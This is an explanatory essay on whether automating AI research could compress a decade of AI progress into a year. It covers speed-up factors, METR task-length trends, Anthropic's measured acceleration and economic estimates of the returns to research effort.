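# A decade of AI progress in a year: how far AI development could speed up, and what might follow

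## What it means to fit a decade of progress into a year

AI companies use their AI systems for a growing share of the work of building new ones, and some people who run or study these companies think this could make AI progress many times faster. In his June 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, imagined doing "a decade's worth of research in a year, or a month". He phrased this as a conditional and gave no date or probability. He also described the help that researchers already get from AI tools as a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems improve AI systems.

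The reference pace is the rate of AI progress in recent years, and the speed-up factor is the rate at any other time divided by the reference pace. Ten years of progress in a year is an average speed-up factor of 10, and ten years in a month is an average factor of 120. Altman's "or a month" would therefore require progress twelve times as fast as a decade in a year, and evidence that makes a factor of 10 plausible may not support a factor of 120.

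A factor of 10 means that AI progress happens ten times as fast. Because that progress compounds, a year of it would not simply make AI systems ten times as good. If the efficiency of AI software doubled once a year at the reference pace, a decade would bring ten doublings, a gain of about a thousandfold. A factor of 10 would fit those doublings into one year, or about one every five weeks. The factor describes the pace of the whole field, not the output of one researcher. Altman reported hearing from scientists who felt two or three times more productive than before AI, but a laboratory whose staff write code three times as fast may still wait as long for its experiments to finish.

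How much progress "a decade" represents also depends on which pace is used as the reference. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the length of the tasks AI systems can complete doubled roughly every seven months at first and about every three months since 2024. Ten years would contain about 17 doublings at the older rate and 40 at the newer one.

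### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In a 1959 report, *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that people could set a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He gave a fuller version in 1965 in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, where he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", he wrote, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

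Good's conclusion depends on an implicit step, which Ord (2026) spells out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The first system builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better at AI research than its predecessor. Such a loop can keep accelerating progress, but it can also raise the speed of progress by a fixed multiple, or fizzle out after a few rounds. Good's premises do not determine which outcome follows, since he said nothing about how much each machine improves on the last or how long each takes to build.

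Sceptics point to the record so far. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) finds no intelligence explosion in the sixty years after Good's paper, and reports that experiments designed to produce one gave modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. The absence of an explosion is weak evidence by itself, because Good's argument starts from a machine that is already better than people at design, and nobody had one. The levelling-off is more relevant, though the systems involved were much less able than the one Good had in mind. Chan and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic and take the possibility of an explosion seriously, also judge that the productivity gains from automating AI research have not yet reached the level that would set one off.

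### Timeline, takeoff and speed

Talk of a decade of progress in a year mixes three separate questions. The first is when AI will reach some stated level of capability, which forecasters call a timeline. The second is how long AI will then take to reach a much higher level, a period they call takeoff. The third is how fast AI will progress during takeoff compared with the reference pace, which is the speed-up factor. The length of takeoff equals the distance between the two levels, measured in years of progress at the reference pace, divided by the average speed-up factor.

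An invented example shows how easily the answers can differ. Three forecasters each consider the progress from full automation of AI research to superintelligence. Full automation is the point at which AI systems can do all AI research and development without people, and superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at almost all cognitive tasks.

| Forecaster | Full automation arrives | Distance to superintelligence at the reference pace | Average speed-up factor | Length of takeoff |
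|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2029 | 10 years | 10 | 1 year |
| Ben | 2029 | 10 years | 2 | 5 years |
| Carla | 2035 | 2 years | 2 | 1 year |

Ana and Ben have the same timeline and disagree only about speed. Ana and Carla both expect a takeoff of one year, but Ana thinks superintelligence requires a lot more progress, which AI will make quickly, while Carla thinks it requires little and that twice the present pace will be enough. Ben and Carla agree only on the speedup factor. A headline saying that Ana and Carla expect superintelligence within a year of automated research would be accurate, but it would omit that only Ana expects a decade of progress in that year.

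In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Good wrote that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century. He was wrong, which is a reason to doubt his sense of timing, but it doesn't settle what would happen once such a machine existed, so the two questions are best kept separate.

The same split appears in current debate. Ajeya Cotra, in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, suspects that many people who worry little about catastrophic risk from AI expect a very short timeline to powerful AI followed by a very slow takeoff. She also cautions that the two expectations are linked in practice, since someone who expects a slow takeoff will probably also expect it to start later.

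### Why AGI and superintelligence are hard to date

Many forecasts start from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that can do roughly all cognitive tasks as well as people. Other writers use the term for much less capable systems. Altman's 2025 essay speaks of "something close to AGI by 2025", which few would say if AGI had to match people at everything. Cotra thinks that writers often weaken the definition, and that people who expect AGI within a year or two are disproportionately likely to have a less demanding version in mind. This makes their takeoff, the time from AGI to superintelligence, look longer than it is. If superintelligence arrives in 2032, a forecaster who counts a 2026 system as AGI will record a takeoff of six years, while one whose stricter standard is first met in 2031 will record one year for the same events.

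AI systems improve unevenly. Chan and colleagues expect that systems could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics or hacking long before they are superhuman in general. There may be a long period in which AI is far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, and no day on which it matches them at everything.

Superintelligence is also hard to pin down because "far better than the best people" doesn't specify how much better. It could mean beating every living mathematician by a little, or doing in a week what the profession would need a century to do. Cotra argues that it is hard to specify how "super" an intelligence is without naming feats it should achieve in the outside world. Full automation of AI research is a more usable milestone because it concerns one kind of work in a handful of organisations. Even then, a company could have systems capable of all the work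 and still keep people in charge of some of it.

### Units of progress

Saying that progress is ten times as fast requires a measure of progress. The usual one is software progress, meaning improvement in algorithms, data and training methods with a fixed stock of chips. *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes it as a fall in the computing power needed to train a system of a given ability. If new methods reach last year's results with a quarter of the computing power, the software has become four times as efficient. Effective compute is that efficiency multiplied by the computing power in use, so a developer who also doubles the computing power has eight times the effective compute.

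If the supply of computing power stopped growing, software would have to improve much faster to fit a decade of AI progress into a year. Suppose, for illustration, that software and growing computing power have each supplied half of recent progress. Software alone would then have to improve at 20 times its recent rate to produce ten years of overall progress in one year. Improving at ten times its recent rate would produce only five years' worth. Forecasters who predict "ten times faster" progress therefore need to specify whether they mean software progress or overall progress.

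One weakness of this measure is that the efficiency gain from a new method can depend on how much computing power the developer uses. In one comparison that Epoch AI discusses, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. Some apparent software progress may therefore come from larger training runs, and those gains would not continue if the supply of chips stopped growing.

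Ord argues that many recent models of AI improving AI describe an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, because they track how much AI labour a given stock of chips can supply. A million copies of a mediocre researcher may never have the idea that one brilliant researcher has. Ord treats these models as something of a lower bound, since AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent, but he notes that no one has yet modelled the intelligence explosion itself.

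### A fast moment and a fast year

A speed-up factor can describe the pace at one moment or the average over a whole period, and the two can differ greatly. A car that takes ten minutes to accelerate from rest to 100 kilometres an hour covers less distance in that time than the roughly 17 kilometres it would cover at a constant 100 kilometres an hour.

Chan and colleagues work through a case in which the gap is large. They start from full automation and assume that, at today's pace, software improvements alone double training efficiency every 4.5 months. From published estimates of how AI research responds to extra effort, they calculate that each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first takes 4.5 months, the second about 3.4 and the third about 2.6. The first nine take about 17 months in total. By then progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and a year of progress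 at the old pace takes about five weeks.

When the pace of progress reaches about ten times today's after 17 months, only about three years and four months' worth of progress has been made. The nine doublings in that time would take 9 × 4.5 = 40.5 months at today's pace, so the average speedup is about 2.4. The first twelve months bring only about 17 months' worth. If the rate then stayed at exactly 10 from month 17 on, the first full decade of progress would be complete about eight months later, or about 25 months after the start. Fitting a decade of progress into one calendar year would require the tenfold rate to last the whole year.

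If the rate never stopped climbing, the doublings under the same rule would become so short that infinitely many of them would fit in before the end of the nineteenth month. Chan and colleagues regard this as impossible, since some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can run only so fast. Because the rule itself sets no limit, the peak rate anyone quotes from such a calculation depends heavily on where they stop it.

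The example's inputs are also uncertain, so it is more useful for showing how rates and totals differ than for forecasting either. The calculation leaves out possible shortages of computing power and data, and it averages estimates from three fields of AI research. For two of those fields, the 90% range includes values at which progress would slow down after full automation.

### AI progress, science and the economy

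Faster progress in AI is a different claim from faster progress in everything else, though writers often move from one to the other. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If "a few" means five, that is an average speedup of 20 times, measured against the pace of technology in general. The speedup in AI itself needed to produce this could be much larger or smaller.

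Cotra proposes to measure the second kind of progress directly. Her baseline is the average rate at which fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft have advanced over the last 20 years or so. She asks how many years of progress at that rate these fields will make in each calendar year once AI can do all the scientists' intellectual work. On the classic fast view, AI improves beyond recognition within months while physical technology hardly changes, and then physical technology advances by centuries' worth in months or less. On the slower view, AI has to automate the physical work behind chips and data centres before the loop speeds up, so outsiders would see the signs earlier. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect AI to speed up research modestly or merely keep it going at its old pace.

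Chan and colleagues acknowledge that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments take time and new materials need supply chains. Even if an AI system designed a better battery in an afternoon, test cells would still take time to charge and discharge.

Economic growth is an even less direct measure of AI progress, because it depends on what people buy and what firms put to use. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a case in which capabilities advance rapidly inside laboratories but their use spreads slowly outside them. A company could then be several years ahead of the reference pace while growth figures looked ordinary, and outsiders would learn little about the gap until the company chose to release what it had built.

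## How fast AI progress runs now

Researchers track AI progress by the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, their scores on collections of tests, and the computing power and efficiency behind them. These measures give different rates, so the baseline pace depends on which one a forecaster picks. AI has also begun to contribute to the pace, so a baseline taken in late 2026 may already include some of the acceleration that forecasters want to measure.

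### The length of tasks

One widely used measure comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. AI agents are systems that use software tools to carry out work in many steps. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reports that agents often had the skills for each step but failed when they had to string many steps together, so METR decided to measure how long a task could be before they failed.

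METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. An agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

Here p is the agent's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and b sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is 50%, so h is the agent's 50% time horizon. The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. If b were 1, the 80% horizon would be a quarter of the 50% horizon.

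The horizon measures a task's difficulty, and when agents can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people do. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5, an OpenAI model with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

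In January 2026, METR (2026) re-estimated the trend with a larger set of tasks. It published another update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the newest models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task they can finish still doubles about every 3.6 months. The yearly growth in the table follows from the doubling times.

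| Period and task set | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019, January 2026 estimate | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Since 2023, January 2026 estimate | 131 days | 7 times |
| Since 2024, January 2026 estimate | 89 days | 17 times |
| Since 2024, older task set | 109 days | 10 times |
| November 2026 update | 3.6 months | 10 times |

Progress "ten times as fast" would mean a doubling every 20 days relative to the first row, or every nine days relative to the third. The measured acceleration so far also depends on the reference period. Compared with the whole period since 2019, the pace since 2024 is already 2.2 times as fast.

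The third and fourth rows cover the same years and differ mainly because METR changed its tasks. With the new set, GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% and that of one early version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, which made the line between them steeper. The individual estimates are also imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes, with a confidence interval from 170 to 729. Of the 31 tasks in the set that take a person eight hours or more, only five had measured human times, and the rest had estimates. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

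The tasks favour AI because they are self-contained, a program can check the answers, and most come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The people timed to set the human baseline also had little background in each task, so METR compares them to new hires. Wiblin, in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, thinks it plausible that someone who already knew the code could finish some of the tasks in a tenth of the time. If so, an eight-hour horizon could correspond to under an hour of an experienced employee's work.

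Even within this set of tasks, each doubling of the time horizon may not be an equal gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans, and found that difficulty hardly changes between about 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

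So the fast growth since 2024 may have come partly from models crossing the flat, easy part of the curve, but that can't explain all of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, had a horizon of 60 minutes, which was already above the flat part. Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes that November. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months.

### Index points and the choice of scale

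The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a broader measure. Epoch AI combines results from about 40 benchmarks, or standard tests for AI systems, into one score. Epoch estimates the recent pace at 14 points a year since late 2024, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the pace is 16.4 points a year for the leading models it has tracked since August 2025. That would be a speed-up of about 17%, if the two versions are comparable.

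Wiblin says the index rose at a roughly constant rate from 2022 to 2024, then two to three times faster from September 2024, when reasoning models arrived. These models are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. He adds that other ways of analysing the data show a smaller acceleration. Epoch AI also found the acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers. Such checks suit reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the successful ones shape its later behaviour. On another test, in which models had no outside tools, Epoch found no similar acceleration, though it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison.

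The faster pace might not last if reinforcement learning caused it. *METR Time Horizons* argues that growth will probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once this kind of training takes up a sizeable share of computing power and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. The 3.6-month doubling in November shows no such slowdown yet.

Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon doubles about every 4.3 months. Progress since late 2024 is therefore a straight line when plotted in index points but an exponential curve when plotted in hours.

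Ord uses chess ratings to show how progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Under the usual rating formula, a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one in the stronger player's favour. A program that gains 100 points a year improves linearly in rating, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by about 78% a year. Neither scale measures how much "smarter" the program has become.

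Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, thinks AI has no good scale for this purpose. Nobody has shown that one more index point, or one more doubling of task length, is always the same amount of extra ability, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of extra heat anywhere on the thermometer. A time horizon can even become infinite without unlimited ability, because, as Ord points out, an infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on a narrow set of tasks. A pocket calculator comes close to perfect reliability on long chains of sums.

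A claim that AI progress has doubled in speed therefore depends on the scale whenever it compares an early stretch of progress with a later one. Comparing the time needed for the same stretch with and without AI's help avoids this problem. If a laboratory would need two years to get from one model to a given successor without AI's help, and needs one year with it, the speed-up is 2 on any scale. However, researchers have to estimate the time needed without AI's help because they can't observe it.

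### Computing power and efficiency

Wiblin estimates that the world's available computing power is growing about threefold a year. The computing power used by a single company or training run can grow faster or slower, since a company can move chips between training, experiments and serving customers.

Software efficiency is harder to measure than growth in computing power. The calculation by Chan and colleagues described earlier assumed that training efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, or grows about 6.3-fold a year. If a company's computing power also tripled, its effective compute would grow about 19-fold in a year. Software would account for roughly 63% of that growth, measured in doublings. A lower estimate of software progress would reduce that share and leave less for automated research to speed up.

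Estimates of the pace of software progress can differ because some inventions, such as the transformer, bring larger gains in larger training runs. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the transformer's gain in Epoch AI's comparison would equal 12 months of software progress in the small runs and 21 months in the larger ones. Someone studying small experiments could therefore estimate a much slower pace than someone studying a company's largest models, even if both measured correctly.

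### How much AI contributes to AI research

Most figures on AI's role in AI research come from AI companies themselves. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that the share of approved code written by AI rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026. Anthropic also found that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because the measure counts lines of code regardless of quality.

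Anthropic has also estimated the share of its research and development that Claude, its family of models, completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026. Anthropic used its own models to make these estimates, so the percentages are uncertain. The increase is harder to dismiss, unless the way the models rate the work also changed.

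Choosing what to investigate matters at least as much to research as writing code, but it is harder to measure and there is less evidence about it. Wiblin discusses an Anthropic test that compared research directions suggested by a Claude model with those chosen by the company's researchers. AI judges rated the model's suggestion better in 64% of cases where the researchers already thought they had gone wrong, but in only 20% of cases where the researchers thought they had chosen well.

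OpenAI announced in September 2026 that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. That claim seems generous given OpenAI's later figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often its coding agents complete research tasks on their own, grouped by how long each task would take a person.

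| Task length for a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Agents' success rates varied widely by type of work, from 79% on tasks that involved monitoring a training run to 35% on launching one and 25% on writing the code that serves models to users. iXBT reports OpenAI's warning that employees may have changed which tasks they delegate as the models improved. The figures would understate the improvement if employees began to delegate harder work, and overstate it if they learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly.

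OpenAI staff also credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, although some researchers working on the first stage of training reported developing ideas together with an agent. Agent time per researcher has grown about elevenfold, from half a working day each day to 5.7 working days, but OpenAI's index scores have not changed by anything close to that factor.

Naam uses such data to argue that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in real research. After allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, he calculates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 16 minutes, and Google's only on tasks of up to nine minutes. On METR's chart, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 80% of the time on tasks of up to four hours in early 2026. Naam calculates that extrapolations from such benchmarks exceed the real figures by 33 times at OpenAI and 41 times at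 Google.

Some of that gap arises because METR timed newcomers, who need longer than an employee who knows the code. Naam accepts that this could account for a gap of up to tenfold, which leaves a factor of three or four unexplained. Even if AI is much less useful than benchmarks suggest, it can still be improving quickly. Success on OpenAI's two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months.

### Surveys and outside tests

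Employees report larger gains than the measurements support. In a survey by METR (2026), respondents estimated that AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, possibly because they knew of earlier findings that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average in informal polls, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), because employees put little effort into their answers and one person's gain does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. In an earlier review of a February risk report, METR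 (2026) criticised Anthropic's staff survey for its sample size, framing and coarse questions.

OpenAI instead asked 101 research employees what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answers were 30% of their team's computing power and, in a separate question, 40% of its staff. OpenAI reports these as an indication of how much researchers value the tools. The trade was hypothetical, but people find it harder to say they would give up that much computing power than to select a multiple such as "ten times".

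Outside researchers have also tested whether agents can do a whole piece of research. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave unpublished research questions from work for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had worked on the questions rejected both results. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

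Two cases are too few to give a success rate, and both companies have released stronger models since July. But the pattern fits METR's newer results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in November METR asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, which is its own staff's job, and the staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement about what is worth doing or believing, and no program can mark the answers.

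### The twofold acceleration at Anthropic

Anthropic had set itself a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez recounts in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that in August 2026 Anthropic reported it had not reached this threshold, because progress had accelerated "by less than a factor of 2". Anthropic then gave METR eleven weeks of access to internal data and staff to examine the claim.

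METR found that scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express. The data included three unreleased models whose training ended between July and October 2026. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae.

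Earlier estimates were lower. Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic estimated a speed-up of 1.5 or more in its technical report on Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 in its report on a smaller model, Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because METR counted the unreleased models.

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to AI. Rodriguez describes part of the reasoning. The scores began to climb faster in October 2025, around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. A burst of hiring or a single research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it lasted. Researchers at Anthropic also reported large gains in their own areas, though they still used AI mainly as an assistant.

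Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

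The visible evidence could also partly reflect a one-off jump. Rodriguez reports Ord's objection that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a jump of this kind. After allowing for it, Ord finds progress only about 1.4 times as fast. In July, Wiblin had read the scores similarly, because the rate of progress seemed to return to normal in the two months after Mythos. The scores of later, unreleased models weaken that reading, since they continued the steep trend.

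Anthropic may also have been catching up with its rivals. Naam thinks this explains much of the acceleration, and cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain a lot of it. OpenAI's scores changed less, which also suggests that the field as a whole has not doubled its pace.

Anthropic has since changed its assessment. Rodriguez reports that in its latest filing for a stock-market listing, the company says the threshold has been crossed, based on the current pace and what it expects from its next models. Anthropic was judging its own progress, at a time when investors had reason to welcome the news.

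The total speedup also differs from the speedup due to AI. If Anthropic's progress is twice as fast as before and AI supplies 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI multiplies the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. With Ord's 1.4 and the same share, AI multiplies it by about 1.3. Whether such gains compound is a separate question. Even by METR's higher estimate, Anthropic would have to move five times as fast as it does now to reach ten times its pace of 2024 and 2025, which would be a decade of progress in a year.

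## How automated research could multiply the pace

Anthropic's twofold acceleration happened while people still directed most of the research. Forecasts of a tenfold speed-up mostly concern the time after full automation, when every improvement in AI software also enlarges the research workforce. Chan and colleagues describe a loop in which AI systems that get better and faster at research do the work of more researchers, and so build still better systems.

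Similar loops have existed for a long time, since better computer chips run better tools for designing chips. But people still did much of the design work, so better tools helped with only part of the job, whereas AI systems could eventually do all of it. The loop is also faster in software than in hardware, because a company can use an improved system in its research almost immediately, while new chips require years of manufacturing and construction. The main estimates therefore look at software alone and hold the stock of chips fixed.

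*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, Forethought, 2025) separates two ways that full automation could change the pace. First, progress could jump to a higher speed when a huge automated workforce arrives. After that, progress could keep accelerating or slow down again, depending on whether the workforce grows fast enough to make up for new ideas becoming harder to find. A jump to eight times the old pace followed by a slow decline would be a large speed-up but not an explosion.

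### The size of the automated workforce

Chan and colleagues estimate how many human researchers one company's chips could match. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The estimate divides the number of tokens a company can generate in a day by the number needed for one day of a researcher's work:

10^13 tokens a day ÷ (5 × 10^5 tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10^7 researchers

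OpenAI alone has enough computing power to generate roughly 10^13 tokens a day. In a benchmark of AI research tasks by Wijk and colleagues, models produced about 500,000 tokens on runs of up to eight hours. If a day of research takes that many tokens, OpenAI could run 20 million automated researchers, compared with the thousands of human researchers the leading AI companies currently employ. Chan and colleagues allow for an error of about tenfold either way, giving a range of 2 million to 200 million.

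This calculation assumes that an AI system as good as a top researcher would cost about as much to run as today's systems. It might cost far more, since models often do better when they reason for longer. If a day of expert work took a hundred times as many tokens, the 20 million would shrink to 200,000, which would still be many times the present workforce. Either way, the company would have to take all of this capacity away from its customers.

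Better software would then allow the same chips to run more automated researchers. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Part of this fall comes from cheaper hardware, but a substantial fraction comes from better software. If the number of automated researchers grew at these rates, it would increase a hundredfold in about two years at the low rate and eight months at the high rate. The number of human researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

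A hundred times as many researchers would not make progress a hundred times as fast, because they would duplicate some of each other's work and some steps have to wait for earlier ones. Chan and colleagues suggest considering the reverse case, in which the field had a tenth as many researchers or they worked at a tenth of the speed. AI progress would then probably slow dramatically. That is a good reason to expect extra labour to help, but it can't be used to estimate how much.

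### The growth equation

Economists who study innovation have a standard equation for how research labour turns into progress. Chan and colleagues apply it to AI software:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software, and dA/dt is how fast that quality improves. E is the effective amount of research labour. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much extra labour helps, and β (beta) describes how quickly new ideas become harder to find as the software improves. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

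(1/A) × dA/dt = E^λ ÷ A^β

If λ is 0.5, a company needs four times as many researchers to double the growth rate. If β is 1, the same researchers achieve only half the growth rate once the software is twice as good.

While people do the research, E depends on hiring. Software can improve at a steady rate only if the workforce keeps growing, because each improvement makes the next harder. With steady growth, software doubles λ/β times for every doubling of research labour. This ratio is the returns to research effort, r. For example, if the number of researchers doubles every two years and software quality doubles every year, r is 2.

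After full automation, research labour depends on the software itself. Chan and colleagues assume that the two grow in proportion, so E = kA, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the growth rate gives:

(1/A) × dA/dt = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

The growth rate now rises with software quality if λ is larger than β, that is, if r is above 1. If r equals 1, the extra labour exactly offsets the harder search and software grows at a constant rate. If r is below 1, software still improves, but each doubling takes longer than the last.

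The equation E = kA is easy to justify when better software lets AI systems run on less computing power. If a system needs half as much, the same chips can run twice as many copies. The equation is much harder to justify when better training produces a more capable system. Chan and colleagues then have to assume that the effective number of researchers grows in line with training efficiency, which they call potentially questionable. There is also no agreed way to weigh a system that needs less computing power against a more capable one, so nobody knows exactly what A should measure.

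### Estimates of r

Estimating r requires knowing how fast software quality and the research labour that produced it have grown. Neither is easy to measure. Eth and Davidson collected estimates of how quickly AI software has become more efficient, and these vary widely by field. The computing power needed to train image-recognition systems to a fixed standard halved about every 16 months between 2012 and 2019. For systems that play the video game Dota, the estimate was a halving every 25 days, based on rougher data over a shorter period.

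The computing power needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% range of 5 to 14. That estimate excludes improvements developers make after the main training run, such as fine-tuning a model for particular uses. The cost of running a language model halved about every 3.6 months, but that includes savings on hardware. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of roughly 6 months for the efficiency of both training and running. They also found that almost half of the families of algorithms they looked at outside AI had essentially not improved on large problems over several decades. If AI researchers had to switch to a very different kind of system, the recent pace of progress in language models might be a poor guide.

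Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They used the number of published papers as a stand-in for research labour and compared its growth with the average growth in software efficiency. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, extend well below the threshold, where the loop would fade.

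Counting papers misses a lot of relevant work. For example, a count of language papers leaves out the computer vision research that inspired a technique the transformer relies on. If the missing research grew more slowly than the counted research, labour grew more slowly than estimated and r should be higher. Ho and Whitfill think this is possible for academic research. They also had only one average growth rate for software in each field and had to assume steady progress, although the arrival of reasoning models may have sped it up.

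Chan and colleagues warn that with a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower than the historical data suggest, because some past software gains depended on larger training runs. But most estimates leave out gains made after the main training run, and including them would raise r.

Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure of research input that includes computing power directly, using data from OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Judging by OpenAI's spending, its computing power grew about 3.7-fold a year. Its staff grew 2.3-fold, and training efficiency in language models grew about 3-fold. They gave computing power two-thirds of the weight, roughly its share of research spending, and staff the remaining third. The combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year, slightly faster than efficiency, so r is about 0.96.

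Even that figure assumes that computing power and labour grow together. If AI researchers multiply but the chips for their experiments don't, only labour, a third of the research input, grows. On this assumption, Ho and Whitfill divide all their estimates of r by three. The range based on counting papers falls from 1.2–1.9 to about 0.4–0.6, which means progress would slow down after full automation. Whether AI progress would accelerate by itself can therefore depend on this correction, which researchers have not been able to measure well.

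### A chain of adjustments to r

Davidson and Houlden apply a much smaller version of the same correction in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They start from Epoch AI's estimate that training efficiency in computer vision doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers, then adjust it for the conditions they expect after full automation.

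| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Starting value from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
| Developers improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger stocks of hardware, which offer new easy gains | 1.7 |
| Researchers have already found more of the easy improvements by 2030 | 1.2 |

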